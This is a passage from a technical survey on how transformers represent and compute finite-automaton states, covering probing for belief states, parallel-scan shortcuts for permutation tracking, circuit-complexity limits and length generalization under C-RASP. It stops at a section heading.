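A large extracted automaton is evidence that the model does not follow a small one exactly, but it does not show what the model does instead. For languages that their transformers learned badly, Zhang and colleagues obtained automata with around 30 states where fewer than ten would normally have been enough. They take this as a sign that the transformers had memorized long patterns. That may be true, but L* would also produce an oversized automaton for a model that counts, or for one that follows a simple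 rule and makes occasional errors, since L* has no tolerance for noise and the automaton must reproduce even a single stray answer. Telling these cases apart takes other methods, such as examining the model's activations or testing it with chosen pairs of prefixes and distinguishing continuations.

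## Finding automaton states in a model's activations

If a model uses an automaton's states, prefixes that lead to the same state should give similar activations, however different the prefixes look, and prefixes that lead to different states should give different activations. For parity, the activations after 1, 0010 and 10101 should share something that the activations after 11 lack.

Whole activation vectors will not match this neatly, because a transformer's residual stream also carries the latest symbol and much else. Researchers therefore look for a projection, a smaller set of coordinates in which the states form separate groups. A linear probe can find such a projection if one exists, but its success is weak evidence of automaton states when the states call for different answers, because any accurate model must separate those. A probe may also succeed when the activations hold only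 a simpler fact that usually goes with the state, such as the latest symbol. The best test cases are pairs of prefixes that call for the same prediction now and different predictions later.

### Automata that never go back

In *Characterizing the Expressivity of Transformer Language Models*, Li and Cotterell (2025) trained small transformers as language models on the languages of three automata, then probed them for the automaton's current state.

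In the language LDP-1, a string must contain an a, with no b₀ before the first a and no b₁ after it. The automaton needs two states, since it only has to record whether an a has appeared. LDP-2 is a longer rule of the same type and needs three. RDP-1 is the mirror image of LDP-1, with no b₀ before the last a and no b₁ after it. It also needs three states:

| Current state | After a | After b₀ | After b₁ | Accepting? |
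|---|---|---|---|---|
| Needs an a (start) | Complete | reject | Needs an a | no |
| Complete | Complete | Closed | Needs an a | yes |
| Closed | reject | Closed | reject | yes |

Any other symbol leaves the state unchanged. If the machine reads b₁ in the Complete state, the latest a cannot have been the last one, so the machine returns to its start state and stays there until it reads another a.

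The best transformers reached 100% accuracy on LDP-1 and LDP-2, where a prediction counts as correct if the automaton allows that symbol next. On RDP-1 the best run reached 98.3%, and the average over all runs was 73.6%. To probe for the automaton's states, Li and Cotterell joined the outputs of every attention and feedforward sublayer into one vector, projected it linearly to two dimensions and fitted a linear classifier. The states of LDP-1 and LDP-2 separated cleanly, while those of RDP-1 were mixed together. Two dimensions might be too few to show a separation for RDP-1, but a nonlinear probe on the full activations did not reach perfect accuracy either.

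A model can score 98.3% without separating the states because the measure counts any legal next symbol as correct. Every symbol that may follow "Needs an a" may also follow "Complete", so a model that confuses the two states can still predict a legal symbol much of the time.

We can predict these results from whether the automaton is partially ordered, meaning that it never returns to a state it has left. Formally, there is a partial order on the states such that q ≤ δ(q, σ) for every state q and symbol σ. The automata for LDP-1 and LDP-2 are partially ordered, but the one for RDP-1 is not, because it can alternate forever between "Needs an a" and "Complete". Parity and brackets of depth 1 fail the condition for the same reason.

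Li and Cotterell prove that an idealized transformer can recognize a regular language if and only if the language's smallest automaton is partially ordered. Their transformer has fixed numerical precision, ordinary softmax attention to strictly earlier symbols, and no information about positions. It can check whether something happened at some earlier position, and it can combine and nest these checks. That is enough for a partially ordered automaton, which never returns to a state it has left, so it is in state q exactly when it has entered q and not yet left it. In RDP-1, the machine has entered and left both of the first two states after the prefix a b₁ a, so knowing which states it has entered and left doesn't determine its current state.

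The proof is about transformers that accept or reject whole strings, and it does not fully apply to language models. *Probability Distributions Computed by Autoregressive Transformers* (Yang, Svete and colleagues, 2025) shows that fixed-precision transformers can express strictly more when they predict one symbol at a time. For example, a model generating brackets of depth 1 needs to know only the latest symbol, because an opening bracket must be followed by a closing one, and after a closing bracket the string either ends or opens a new pair. In RDP-1, the latest symbol is not enough when a neutral symbol comes after the a or b₁ that set the state. The models in these experiments also lacked positional encodings, which most language models have, so the result does not show that an ordinary language model would mix up the same states.

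### Belief states

The symbols that an automaton has read determine its state. When the text comes from a random source, an observer can often say only how likely each state is. The standard model of such a source is a hidden Markov model, which has a finite set of hidden states and, at each step, moves to a new state and emits a symbol with fixed probabilities. The observer sees only the symbols. The observer's belief state is the probability of each hidden state given the symbols so far, and it contains all the information in those symbols that helps predict future ones.

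Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, illustrate this with a source that repeats a 0, a 1 and a random bit. An observer who starts at an unknown point in the cycle and sees 01 knows that the random bit comes next. After 10, the source is equally likely to be about to emit its fixed 0 or its fixed 1. The next symbol is therefore equally likely to be 0 or 1 in both cases, but the belief states differ, because 010 must continue with 0 and 100 must continue with 1. There are seven belief states across all prefixes, so the ideal observer of this three-state source is a finite automaton with seven states.

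Other sources need infinitely many belief states. One of them is Mess3, which has three hidden states. In the version that Shai and colleagues used, the source stays in its current state with probability 0.9 and moves to each of the others with probability 0.05. It then emits a letter. State 1 favours A, state 2 favours B and state 3 favours C, each with probability 0.85, and each of the other two letters has probability 0.075. If η is the row of current beliefs and x the new symbol, the updated belief is

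η′ = η T⁽ˣ⁾ / (η T⁽ˣ⁾ **1**),

where entry (i, j) of the matrix T⁽ˣ⁾ is the probability of moving from state i to state j and emitting x. The column of ones, **1**, adds up the entries above the line, so that the new beliefs sum to 1.

If the observer starts with equal beliefs and reads A, the beliefs become (0.85, 0.075, 0.075). The source may change state before the next letter, so the beliefs then become (0.7725, 0.11375, 0.11375). If the next letter is B, the observer multiplies these by the probabilities that each state emits B, which are 0.075, 0.85 and 0.075. The products are about 0.0579, 0.0967 and 0.0085, and their sum, 0.163, is the probability the observer assigned to B before reading it. Dividing by the sum gives the new beliefs, (0.355, 0.593, 0.052). A second A would instead have raised the belief in state 1 to 0.975.

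Further letters keep producing new beliefs. These beliefs form a fractal when plotted in a triangle whose corners each represent certainty about one state. So although three states generate the data, no finite automaton can track the beliefs exactly. This is a reason to expect that a network's activations won't form a small set of clusters, even when the source is finite.

### What transformers trained on random sources represent

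Shai and colleagues trained a four-layer transformer to predict the next letter of Mess3 sequences, with a context of ten letters, and fitted a linear regression from its final residual stream to the ideal beliefs. The regression reproduced the fractal and did equally well on held-out inputs. When they shuffled which belief went with which input, the regression mapped every point to the centre of the triangle. Regression would therefore not produce the fractal from just any set of activations.

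Mess3 cannot show that the model holds more than its next prediction, however, because its beliefs are a linear function of the next-letter probabilities. For this, Shai and colleagues used a source that emits two random bits and then a third that is 1 if the first two differ. It has 36 belief states, many of which give the same prediction for the next bit. The distances between belief states in the fitted projection closely followed the ideal distances (R² = 0.95) and only loosely followed distances between next-bit predictions (R² = 0.31). (R² is the share of the variation that a fit accounts for.)

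The regression recovered these 36 states only when it used all layers at once. That makes sense for a model that can discard distinctions it no longer needs before the final prediction. But a regression on all layers also has several times as many inputs, so the finding is somewhat weaker evidence than one from a single layer. Shai and colleagues also note that they did not test whether the model performs Bayesian updates. Their evidence supports the claim that one can decode the states, but it does not show how the model computes them.

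Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025) studied that question in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, using a one-layer transformer trained on Mess3. An ideal observer updates its previous belief at each letter, but attention within one layer cannot do this. In the trained model, each earlier letter instead contributes a vector that points towards one corner of the triangle, and attention adds these vectors with weights that depend almost entirely on how far back each letter is. In one of their models, each step further back multiplied the weight by 0.55, so a letter six places further back counted for less than 3% as much.

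The sum treats the letters as independent evidence, which they are not. The activations after attention therefore form a fractal with a different shape from that of the ideal beliefs, and they match those beliefs only after the MLP. Piotrowski and colleagues derived both the intermediate shape and the attention weights from theory. The model gets very close to the right belief at each position without computing it from the belief at the previous position, which a probe on the final layer alone could not have shown.

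### Belief states in pretrained models

These small transformers were trained on only one source. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (Balcells, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested six pretrained language models of up to nine billion parameters on sources they had to learn from the prompt. Each prompt was a sequence of 20,000 letters from one of 40 hidden Markov models, most of them designed for the study. The models' predictions improved over the first 5,000 to 10,000 letters and then levelled off. On the last 5,000 letters, linear probes recovered the beliefs with an R² between 0.83 and 0.99 at the best layer, while probes for shuffled or random beliefs failed.

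Balcells and colleagues also replaced the activations at the last ten positions with ones that their fitted map assigned to a different belief. The model's prediction moved towards the one that this belief implies, while inserting random beliefs did not have that effect. This is better evidence that the model uses the belief than a probe alone provides. However, changing the belief usually changes the correct next-letter prediction too, so the intervention may have worked by altering that prediction directly. When they changed the belief in directions that leave the next prediction alone, activations in later layers also changed. It is unresolved whether this kind of change affects predictions further ahead.

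Two results also cast doubt on whether the models follow the ideal update closely. The largest model's typical predictions were about as accurate as predictions based on only the last three to five letters. For three of the four families of sources, probes did surprisingly well on sequences in which each letter depended on at most the one before. Some of the information that the probes decode as belief may therefore be a record of recent letters.

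In *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs*, Dai, Gao and colleagues (2026) compared 12 pretrained models with several known prediction algorithms on 75 hidden Markov models, and no single algorithm matched the models throughout. They also trained a one-layer transformer on a single source, and it attended mainly to the most recent symbols. Its output weights were almost identical to those of the best linear predictor based on the last eight symbols.

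When old symbols quickly lose their influence, as in the attention weights that Piotrowski and colleagues measured, the last few symbols nearly determine the belief state. A probe can then recover the belief state from a model that merely stores those symbols. A better test of whether a model computes belief states would use sources in which an early symbol matters for a long time. Dai and colleagues also found information in early layers of pretrained models that later computation bypassed. This gap between what one can decode and what the model uses also appears in counting.

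### Looking for states in ordinary text

In ordinary text, nobody knows the correct states in advance, so there are no labels to train a probe on. One alternative is a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to express a model's activations as a sum of a few "features" from a large dictionary. Each feature is active on a small share of tokens, and people can often say what those tokens have in common.

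In *Towards Monosemanticity* (Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, 2023), Trenton Bricken and colleagues applied this method to a one-layer language model and found groups of features that resemble finite automata. In their two-state example, which covers variable names such as ARRAY_MAX_VALUE, one feature is active on the words in capitals and makes an underscore more likely, while a second is active on the underscore and makes another word in capitals more likely. If the model writes the underscore, the second feature becomes active at the next step, and if it then writes another word in capitals, the first becomes active again. A group of four features tracks HTML tags and line breaks in the same way.

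These loops run through the text, since the active feature raises the probability of a token, and the token, once written, activates the next feature. Written intermediate steps also carry a state from token to token, and researchers have found neurons grouped by state in models that use them. In the one-layer model, though, Bricken and colleagues explain that the features were learned separately to predict existing text, not as parts of a mechanism, and that they link up because the text has these patterns. In the variable-name example, the state is little more than the type of the latest token, so the loop requires hardly any memory.

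The number of states also depends on the dictionary, even when the model is the same. A dictionary with 512 features has a single feature for base64, a way of writing binary data as letters and digits. That feature forms a loop with itself, which gives a one-state description. In a larger dictionary the feature splits into three, and the description becomes more complicated. One of the three is active on single digits and predicts that the next token will not be a digit, because the tokenizer would have merged two neighbouring digits into one token.

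The causal tests in this work change individual features. For example, removing a feature for Arabic script made the model worse at predicting Arabic characters, and holding that feature at a high value after a list of numbers changed what the model wrote next. For the loops, Bricken and colleagues report which tokens activate each feature and which tokens it makes more likely. They do not report moving a loop from one state to another and checking whether the model then continues as the automaton would.

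In *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, Levinson (2026) searched for belief states in Google's Gemma-2-9B. The search found 13 groups of features whose combined activity seemed to fill a triangle or tetrahedron, as beliefs about three or four hidden states would. But features that each respond to a different kind of text can produce the same shape, so Levinson tested whether a token's position within the shape predicted the model's next-token probabilities better than the best single feature did. Five of the 13 groups passed at least one version of this test, while none of three randomly assembled groups did.

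Only one of the five groups also had support from an intervention. Its corners seem to correspond to writing in the first, second and third person. When Levinson pushed the activations towards a chosen corner, a second language model judged that the continuation matched that corner 42% of the time, compared with up to 36% for the random groups. This group passed the prediction test near the corners but failed in the interior of the triangle, where the activations would have to lie if the model were uncertain between hidden states.

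## How a transformer computes a state without stepping through the input

A transformer with far fewer layers than input symbols cannot apply an automaton's transition table one symbol at a time. Transformers with only a few layers can still follow some automata across 100 symbols, because the effect of a stretch of input can be worked out without knowing the automaton's state at the start of it.

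A parallel shortcut is a correct computation of an automaton's states in far fewer layers than there are input symbols. Here "shortcut" means only that the computation is shallow, although the word often refers to a misleading pattern a network has learned from its training data.

### Composing symbols in pairs

In the shell game, a ball lies under one of three cups. Suppose the symbol L swaps the left and middle cups, R swaps the middle and right cups, and N does nothing. The automaton for this game has three states, which are the ball's possible positions, numbered 1, 2 and 3 from left to right. Each symbol is a function from old positions to new ones, and we can write it as a list of where it sends 1, 2 and 3. L is 213, R is 132 and N is 123.

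Reading two symbols applies their functions in order, and the result is another function on the three positions. L followed by R takes the ball from 1 to 2 and then to 3, from 2 to 1, and from 3 to 2, so LR is 312. The transition monoid of an automaton is the set of all functions that input strings produce, with composition as its operation. The shell game's monoid contains all six rearrangements of three positions, and the monoid for parity contains two functions, "keep" and "flip".

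Some functions cannot be undone. For example, on a row of three squares where a step into the wall has no effect, two steps to the left lead to the leftmost square from anywhere, so the steps before them don't affect the final position. The transition monoid of this automaton has eight functions, and three of them send every square to the same place.

We can group the functions in a composition any way we like, as long as we keep them in order. To find the effect of four symbols, we can compose the functions for the first two, compose the functions for the last two, and then compose the results. The two pairs do not depend on each other, so a parallel machine can handle them at the same time. For the eight symbols L R R N L N R L, this takes three rounds.

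| Round | Symbols covered by each function | Functions |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 213, 132, 132, 123, 213, 123, 132, 213 |
| 1 | 2 | 312, 132, 213, 231 |
| 2 | 4 | 213, 321 |
| 3 | 8 | 231 |

The last function sends 1 to 2, so a ball that starts under the left cup ends under the middle one. Following the ball one symbol at a time takes it through positions 2, 3, 2, 2, 1, 1, 1 and 2, which gives the same answer. Doubling the length of the input adds one round, so 1,000 symbols take ten rounds and a million take twenty.

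A model that has to give the state after every symbol can use an associative scan, which composes the symbols' state-transition functions for all positions in parallel. In the first layer, each position combines its own symbol's function with that of the symbol before it. In the second layer, it combines the result with the one from two positions back, in the third with the one from four back, and so on. After layer l, each position holds the combined effect of the latest 2^l symbols, or of all the symbols so far if there are fewer.

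Liu and colleagues proved that a transformer can carry out this scan for any automaton, using log₂ T layers (rounded up) for inputs of length T. An input of 100 symbols therefore needs only seven layers. In each layer, one attention head copies the function stored at the earlier position, a second head copies the one at the current position, and the MLP composes the two. Positions are encoded as points on a circle, so looking back a fixed distance means rotating by a fixed angle. For an automaton with |Q| states, each position needs a vector of 2|Q| + 2 numbers, and the width of the MLP grows with |Q|².

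### Memory units and counters

Many automata need even fewer layers, because an attention head can combine all earlier positions at once instead of just two. The flip-flop, the smallest rewritable memory, stores the last value written, and other symbols leave it unchanged. One head can simulate it if attention scores rise with position and symbols that write nothing get a penalty. The latest write then gets the highest score, and the head copies its value. A counter that keeps the remainder of a running sum after division by n (parity, when n = 2) also needs only one layer, in which attention adds the numbers and the MLP finds the remainder.

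These two devices are the building blocks in a theorem that Kenneth Krohn and John Rhodes published in 1965, which states that a cascade of simple components can simulate any finite automaton. Each component reads the input symbol and the states of the components before it. The components are memory units and simple groups. A group is a monoid in which every function can be undone, and a simple group is one that does not break down into smaller groups, much as a prime number does not factor. An automaton is solvable if counters are the only groups it needs.

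Liu and colleagues illustrate a cascade with a car on a circular track. "Advance" moves the car one place in the direction it faces, and "reverse" turns it round. With four places, numbered 0 to 3, the automaton has eight states. Suppose the car starts at place 0 and the input is three advances, a reverse, an advance, a reverse and two more advances. The first component of the cascade is a parity machine that counts the reverses, which gives the car's direction at each step. The second component counts modulo 4, adding or subtracting 1 for each advance depending on that direction. The total is 1 + 1 + 1 − 1 + 1 + 1 = 4, so the car is back at place 0. Each component only has to compute a sum, however long the input is, and the cascade never computes the car's place from its previous place.

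For every solvable automaton with |Q| states, Liu and colleagues construct a transformer whose depth is at most on the order of |Q|² log |Q|, regardless of the input's length. The network can be very wide, however. Their bound on the MLP's width includes a term of the form |Q|^(2^|Q|), which is about 10^22 for five states. The construction would therefore be a poor guess at what a trained model of ordinary size does.

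Sometimes there is a much simpler shortcut. Suppose a machine on a row of four squares, numbered 0 to 3, starts on square 0 and moves five steps right, two left and one right. If we ignore the walls, the running totals are 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 4, 3 and 4. The last total cannot be the answer because there is no square 4. To correct it, we take the shortest stretch at the end that contains as many different totals as there are squares, which here is 2, 3, 4, 5, 4, 3, 4. A machine whose total varies that much must have touched a wall. The highest total in the stretch, 5, came after the lowest, 2, so the machine was at the right-hand wall, on square 3, when the total was 5. The total has since fallen by one, so it is now on square 2.

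Liu and colleagues proved that this rule always works and that two transformer layers can carry it out for a row of any length. The first layer computes the running totals. In the second, each head looks for the latest position whose total differs from the current one by a particular amount, and the MLP compares how recent these positions are. (Two layers suffice only if the network can also take a maximum over several values in one step. Otherwise the last MLP has to be deeper or much wider.)

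*An expressivity analysis of hierarchical modelling in deep transformers via bounded-depth grammars* (Nandakumar, Qu et al., 2026) gives related constructions for nested structures, using transformers whose depth grows in proportion to the depth of the grammar.

### Why five objects are harder than four

The number of states in an automaton is a poor guide to how many layers a transformer needs to simulate it. A counter modulo 1,000 has 1,000 states but takes one layer. A shell game with five cups has only five states, but it has no constant-depth solution of the Krohn–Rhodes kind, because the rearrangements of five objects, unlike those of three or four, do not form a solvable group.

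David Barrington showed in 1986 that permutations of five objects can encode logical formulas. Suppose a stretch of input X performs a permutation σ if some statement is true and changes nothing if it is false, and Y does the same with a permutation τ for another statement. Performing X, then Y, then undoing X, then undoing Y has no net effect if either statement is false. If both are true, the result is a third permutation, and with five objects σ and τ can be chosen so that all three are of the same type. The whole sequence can then serve as the X of a larger formula, and this can be repeated to any depth. In a solvable group, repeating the construction eventually produces only the permutation that does nothing, so formulas can be nested this way only to a limited depth.

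Tracking permutations of five objects is as hard as any problem in NC¹, the class of problems that can be solved by circuits of two-input gates whose depth grows with the logarithm of the input length. Another class, TC⁰, allows only circuits of fixed depth, but their gates can take a majority vote over any number of inputs. A transformer with a fixed number of layers and limited numerical precision can do no more than a TC⁰ circuit of polynomial size, because majority gates can compute the sums that attention requires. Liu and colleagues conclude that no such transformer of polynomial width can simulate a non-solvable automaton at every length, unless TC⁰ and NC¹ are the same class.

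Most researchers believe that the classes differ, and *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026) mentions composition in non-solvable groups as a problem that might separate them. But this was still unproven in June 2026, when *Depth Lower Bounds for ReLU Networks with Binary Inputs* (2026) described strong lower bounds for TC⁰ as a central open problem.

The limit applies as inputs grow without bound, so it matters less in practice. The associative scan needs only one more layer each time the input length doubles, so a model with seven layers has enough depth to simulate any automaton on 100 symbols.

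### What shallow transformers learn

These constructions show that suitable weights exist, but training might not find them. Liu and colleagues tested this on the 19 automata mentioned earlier, using models of 1 to 16 layers and fresh random sequences of 100 symbols. Even a two-symbol alphabet allows 2^100 such sequences, and the models saw at most a few million, so they could not have memorized the answers. For seven of the tasks, the table gives the percentage of positions at which a model output the correct state.

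| Task | Best of 20 runs, 2 layers | 4 layers | 8 layers | 16 layers | Median run, 8 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row of nine squares | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Parity | 99.8 | 100 | 99.7 | 100 | 84.9 |
| Car on a four-place track | 98.0 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Quaternion group | 49.2 | 60.4 | 100 | 100 | 89.2 |
| Even permutations of five objects | 23.1 | 46.7 | 100 | 100 | 99.4 |
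| All permutations of four objects | 17.6 | 27.1 | 72.5 | 99.9 | 43.6 |
| All permutations of five objects | 11.8 | 19.7 | 51.8 | 99.9 | 37.6 |

The best and median runs differ greatly on several tasks. Training was unstable, and some runs got worse as they went on. The best run shows that training can find a shortcut, but a typical run may not, even for parity.

The theory predicts some of these results well. The quaternion group has eight elements, as many as the car has states, but unlike the car's group, it does not split into two smaller components. The construction for it is more complicated, and the trained models needed six layers instead of three to reach 99%. Whether an automaton is solvable was a less useful predictor. The group of even permutations of five objects is not solvable, yet models exceeded 99% on it with seven layers, while they needed 13 for the group of all permutations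 of four objects, which is solvable. Liu and colleagues suggest that a larger group may be easier to learn because its labels carry more information about the input.

They also trained models on labels that gave only part of the state. With five objects, for example, the label showed only one entry of the current permutation. The best model still reached 99.6% accuracy on sequences of 40 symbols, which requires tracking parts of the state that the current label does not show. Leaving out the labels at most positions lowered accuracy more. On permutations of five objects, the transformers became less accurate as labels became rarer, but recurrent networks did not.

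Attention patterns give some evidence of how the models computed the answer for the row of nine squares. In a four-layer model, a head in the first layer spread its attention evenly over all earlier symbols, as it would if it were computing running totals. Heads in the last layer concentrated on the latest visits to a wall and gave no weight to anything earlier. This fits the two-step construction, but attention patterns alone cannot establish that the model uses it, and Liu and colleagues do not claim that it does.

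### Parity by counting

An attention head with equal scores computes the average m/t after t symbols, m of which are 1s. This average does not determine the parity, because an average of one half can come from a single 1 in two symbols or two 1s in four. Liu and colleagues therefore add a padding token at the start of the input. At position t, this token receives 2T − t times as much attention as each ordinary symbol, where T is the maximum length. The total weight is then 2T at every position, so the head outputs m/2T, which is proportional to the number of 1s.

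With T = 8 and the string 1011, the head outputs 1/16, 1/16, 2/16 and 3/16. The MLP must map these values to odd, odd, even and odd. This is difficult because standard MLP units compute piecewise linear functions, and a function with finitely many pieces can alternate between two values only finitely many times. The construction uses four units to build a separate bump for each possible count, which takes 404 units for strings of up to 100 bits.

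The bumps are independent, so learning the right answer for 20 ones does not help a network find the right answer for 35. A model that counts should therefore fail on counts it has rarely seen. An MLP with periodic units, such as sine waves, would not have this problem.

The parity models that failed on unusual strings had been trained on sequences of 40 random bits, which contain between 12 and 28 ones more than 99% of the time. They made more errors on strings with unusually few ones than on strings with unusually many. The models had seen low counts in training, because they were trained to output the parity after every symbol, but those counts occurred mostly near the start of a string. In the test, they also occurred near the end. Accuracy at low counts improved significantly when Liu and colleagues randomly shifted the position numbers during training. This suggests that the models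 had associated the count with the position, which would be natural for a network whose attention produces m/t.

Training the transformer to write down each state and biasing it towards recent symbols removed these errors but lost the shortcut's speed. Counts are not always a weakness. C-RASP, a small programming language of counts and comparisons, helps predict which tasks transformers can still do on longer inputs.

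### Two mechanisms for tracking permutations

Belinda Li, Zifan Carl Guo and Jacob Andreas looked for shortcuts inside trained models in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*. Most of their experiments used Pythia-160M, a 12-layer language model already trained on ordinary text. They trained it further to output the arrangement of three or five objects after each permutation in a sequence of 100. Three objects have six possible arrangements, and five have 120.

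They considered four algorithms. A sequential model would apply one more permutation in each layer. A parallel model would find the arrangement in a fixed number of layers, which is possible for three objects but, if TC⁰ and NC¹ differ, not for five. An associative model would use the scan. A parity-associative model would first compute the arrangement's parity, which is whether it takes an even or odd number of swaps to produce, and then use a scan to find the rest. Parity is easy to compute separately because it depends only on how many of the permutations in the sequence are odd.

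To tell the algorithms apart, Li, Guo and Andreas used activation patching on pairs of sequences that differed only in their first permutation. They replaced the activations at the first k positions in one layer with those from the other sequence. If this changes the final answer, some of those positions still hold information about the first permutation that the last position has not yet used. In deeper layers this information has moved further along the sequence, so k has to be larger to change the answer. How fast k grows with depth and how accurate probes are at each layer both depend on the algorithm.

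| Algorithm | Length of prefix needed to change the answer | Probe for the arrangement | Probe for parity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential | Grows by one position per layer | Improves linearly with depth | Improves linearly, or stays flat |
| Parallel | Short up to a fixed layer, after which no prefix works | Perfect from a fixed layer | Perfect from a fixed layer |
| Associative | Doubles with each layer | Improves exponentially | Improves exponentially, or stays flat |
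| Parity-associative | Doubles if both answers have the same parity; otherwise a full change also requires replacing the early layers where parity is computed | Improves exponentially | Perfect from a fixed layer |

Each trained model matched either the associative or the parity-associative pattern, and patching and probing always indicated the same one. No model showed signs of the sequential algorithm, which would have used up the layers long before the hundredth permutation. The parallel algorithm did not appear either, even for three objects, where a constant-depth solution exists, so training does not necessarily find the shallowest possible solution.

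In the parity-associative models on three objects, a probe at around the second layer gave the correct arrangement a probability of about one third. Parity alone would give this probability, since three of the six arrangements are even and three are odd. These models also had attention heads that attended almost only to odd permutations. By one measure, the strongest of these heads favoured odd permutations over 90% of the range of sequence lengths tested, while no head in the associative model exceeded 4%. In some associative models, a linear probe could not find the parity at any layer, although the arrangement, which determines the parity, was easy to read from the last layer.

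The associative models were usually more robust. Both types were almost perfect up to a certain input length, typically close to the training length, and then became much less accurate. In associative models, accuracy on the arrangement and on its parity fell below 98% at the same length. In parity-associative models, the parity stayed accurate on longer inputs than the arrangement did. Li, Guo and Andreas suspect that the second stage of these models, which finds the rest of the arrangement, is brittle and may depend on heuristics or memorization. A model can therefore use an exact algorithm for one part of the state and a less reliable method for the rest.

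Small differences in training, sometimes only in the order of the data, could determine which mechanism a model learned. GPT-2 models were split about evenly between the associative and parity-associative mechanisms, while Pythia models tended to become associative if they had already trained on text and parity-associative if they had not. Model size had little effect. Training a model first to predict parity pushed it towards the parity-associative mechanism, and training it first on artificial documents whose symbols clustered by topic made it associative.

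Li, Guo and Andreas stress that each pattern is necessary for its algorithm but not sufficient. Their experiments give stronger evidence against step-by-step simulation than for the scan. When they drew the strongest attention links in associative models, they found a tree that widened with depth, as a scan would produce, but with redundant and crossing branches. The models may be running several overlapping trees, or something that only resembles a scan.

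### Which states the model computes

In an ideal scan, the answer after eight symbols depends on the states after symbols 1, 2 and 4, but not on those after 3, 5, 6 and 7. The model still computes the state after symbol 7, because it has to output that state at position 7, but position 8 never reads it. Overwriting it would leave the next answer unchanged, as in a model that computes parity by counting. So the causal claim is false if it means that the model computes each state from the one before, even if the automaton matches every answer and a probe can recover every state from the last layer.

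Probing earlier layers for states can also be misleading. In the shell game, after two layers of the scan, position 8 holds the function 321, which is the joint effect of the last four symbols. Two inputs that end in the same four symbols produce the same activations there, even if the ball is under different cups. A probe at this layer would therefore succeed in finding the function but do badly at finding the ball's position.

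When a model uses a scan, the transition monoid describes its activations better than the list of states does, though the monoid can be much larger. With five cups, there are five states and 120 functions in the monoid. A model that computes parity by counting 1s needs another description, because its count is neither a state of the parity machine nor an element of its transition monoid.

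## Which finite-state tasks transformers carry over to longer inputs

A transformer trained on strings of up to 50 symbols can get all of them right without having learned the underlying rule. It may have memorized patterns or be using a method that happens to work at those lengths. Testing it on longer strings helps distinguish these cases, since a lookup tree that covers 50 symbols has no branch for the 51st. Researchers therefore treat length generalization, which means staying correct on inputs longer than any seen in training, as a sign that a transformer has learned an algorithm rather than a length-dependent heuristic. *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* (Henry, Rizvi-Martel and Hahn, 2026) calls length generalization "diagnostic".

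Success at ten times the training length makes memorization very unlikely, but doesn't show which of several correct algorithms the model uses. Failure is harder to interpret. For example, a parity model that counts 1s has learned a kind of rule but still fails on unfamiliar counts.

Making the model bigger often does not help it handle longer inputs. *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments from 2021 in which models with 50 million to 3 billion parameters learned to add 15-digit numbers but could not add 20-digit ones. Models trained on 30-digit numbers could add 60-digit ones, and beyond a certain point extra training data made little difference. So the task and the length of the training examples seem to matter more than scale, and theorists have tried to identify which tasks transformers can carry over to longer inputs.

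### Programs that only count and compare

In 2021 Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav designed RASP, a programming language whose operations mirror what a transformer's layers can do. In 2023 Hattie Zhou and colleagues proposed the RASP-L conjecture, that transformers generalize to inputs longer than those they were trained on if and only if the task has a short program in RASP-L, a restricted version of RASP. Their experiments supported the conjecture, but it was too informal to prove. In 2025 Xinting Huang and colleagues made it precise using a smaller language called C-RASP, for "counting RASP".

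A C-RASP program computes values at every position of a string, using only that position and the ones before it. *From Expressivity to Sample Complexity* (Rizvi-Martel, Bhattamishra and colleagues, 2026) lists the operations. A program can check which symbol is at a position and combine yes-or-no values with "not" and "and". It can also count the positions so far where a yes-or-no value is "yes", add and subtract such counts, and compare them. Its answer is the last yes-or-no value it computes at the final position. C-RASP has no operation for finding a remainder or for finding the most recent position with some property.

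Attention is well suited to comparing counts. A head that scores all positions equally outputs a count divided by the number of symbols so far. Comparing two counts requires only the sign of their difference, which stays the same when both are divided by the same number, but determining whether a count is odd requires its exact value.

Balanced brackets make a good example. The following program accepts balanced strings nested at most two deep:

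1. Count the opening brackets so far and the closing brackets so far.
2. Subtract the second count from the first to get the depth.
3. Mark the position as an error if the depth is below 0 or above 2.
4. Count the errors so far.
5. Accept if there are no errors and the depth is 0.

On the string `())()(` it computes these values:

| Symbol | ( | ) | ) | ( | ) | ( |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening brackets so far | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
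| Closing brackets so far | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Depth | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Error here? | no | no | yes | no | yes | no |
| Errors so far | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

The string has three brackets of each type and ends at depth 0, but the program rejects it because of the two errors. Step 4 counts positions that were marked using earlier counts, so the program has two levels of nested counting. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues note that a language has a C-RASP program with k levels of nested counting exactly when some transformer with k layers recognizes it, given fixed numerical precision outside attention.

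The state of the task's finite automaton is the bracket depth. If a trained transformer ran this program, a probe would find that state at every position, and the automaton would match the transformer's outputs at every length. But the transformer, like a parity model that counts, would compute each depth from all the symbols so far rather than from the previous depth. A model could therefore generalize perfectly to longer inputs without ever applying the automaton's transition table.

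### A guarantee in the limit

Huang and colleagues proved that transformers length-generalize on every task with a C-RASP program, under an idealized model of training. Because a real transformer has a limited context, their proof uses a "limit transformer" with unlimited context. Izzo, Nichani and Lee (2025), in *Quantitative Bounds for Length Generalization in Transformers*, describe the conditions it must meet. Its position vectors must repeat with a fixed period. Position may otherwise affect attention only through the distance between two symbols, and only up to some fixed distance. Without conditions like these, a model could behave one way up to position 1,000 and another way afterwards, and no set of shorter strings would reveal the change.

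The learner in the proof is also idealized, in that it does not follow gradient descent. It receives data of increasing length and, at some finite training length, has ruled out every candidate except the correct one. The theorem gives no indication of how large that length is.

The other half of the conjecture, that transformers fail on tasks without a C-RASP program, rests on experiments. In *On the Ability of Transformers to Verify Plans*, Sarrof, Du and colleagues (2026) write that a program provably guarantees length generalization, while transformers "empirically tend not to" length-generalize without one. Mathematicians can prove that a given task has no program, but this doesn't prove that a trained transformer will fail on it.

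### Two languages that look alike

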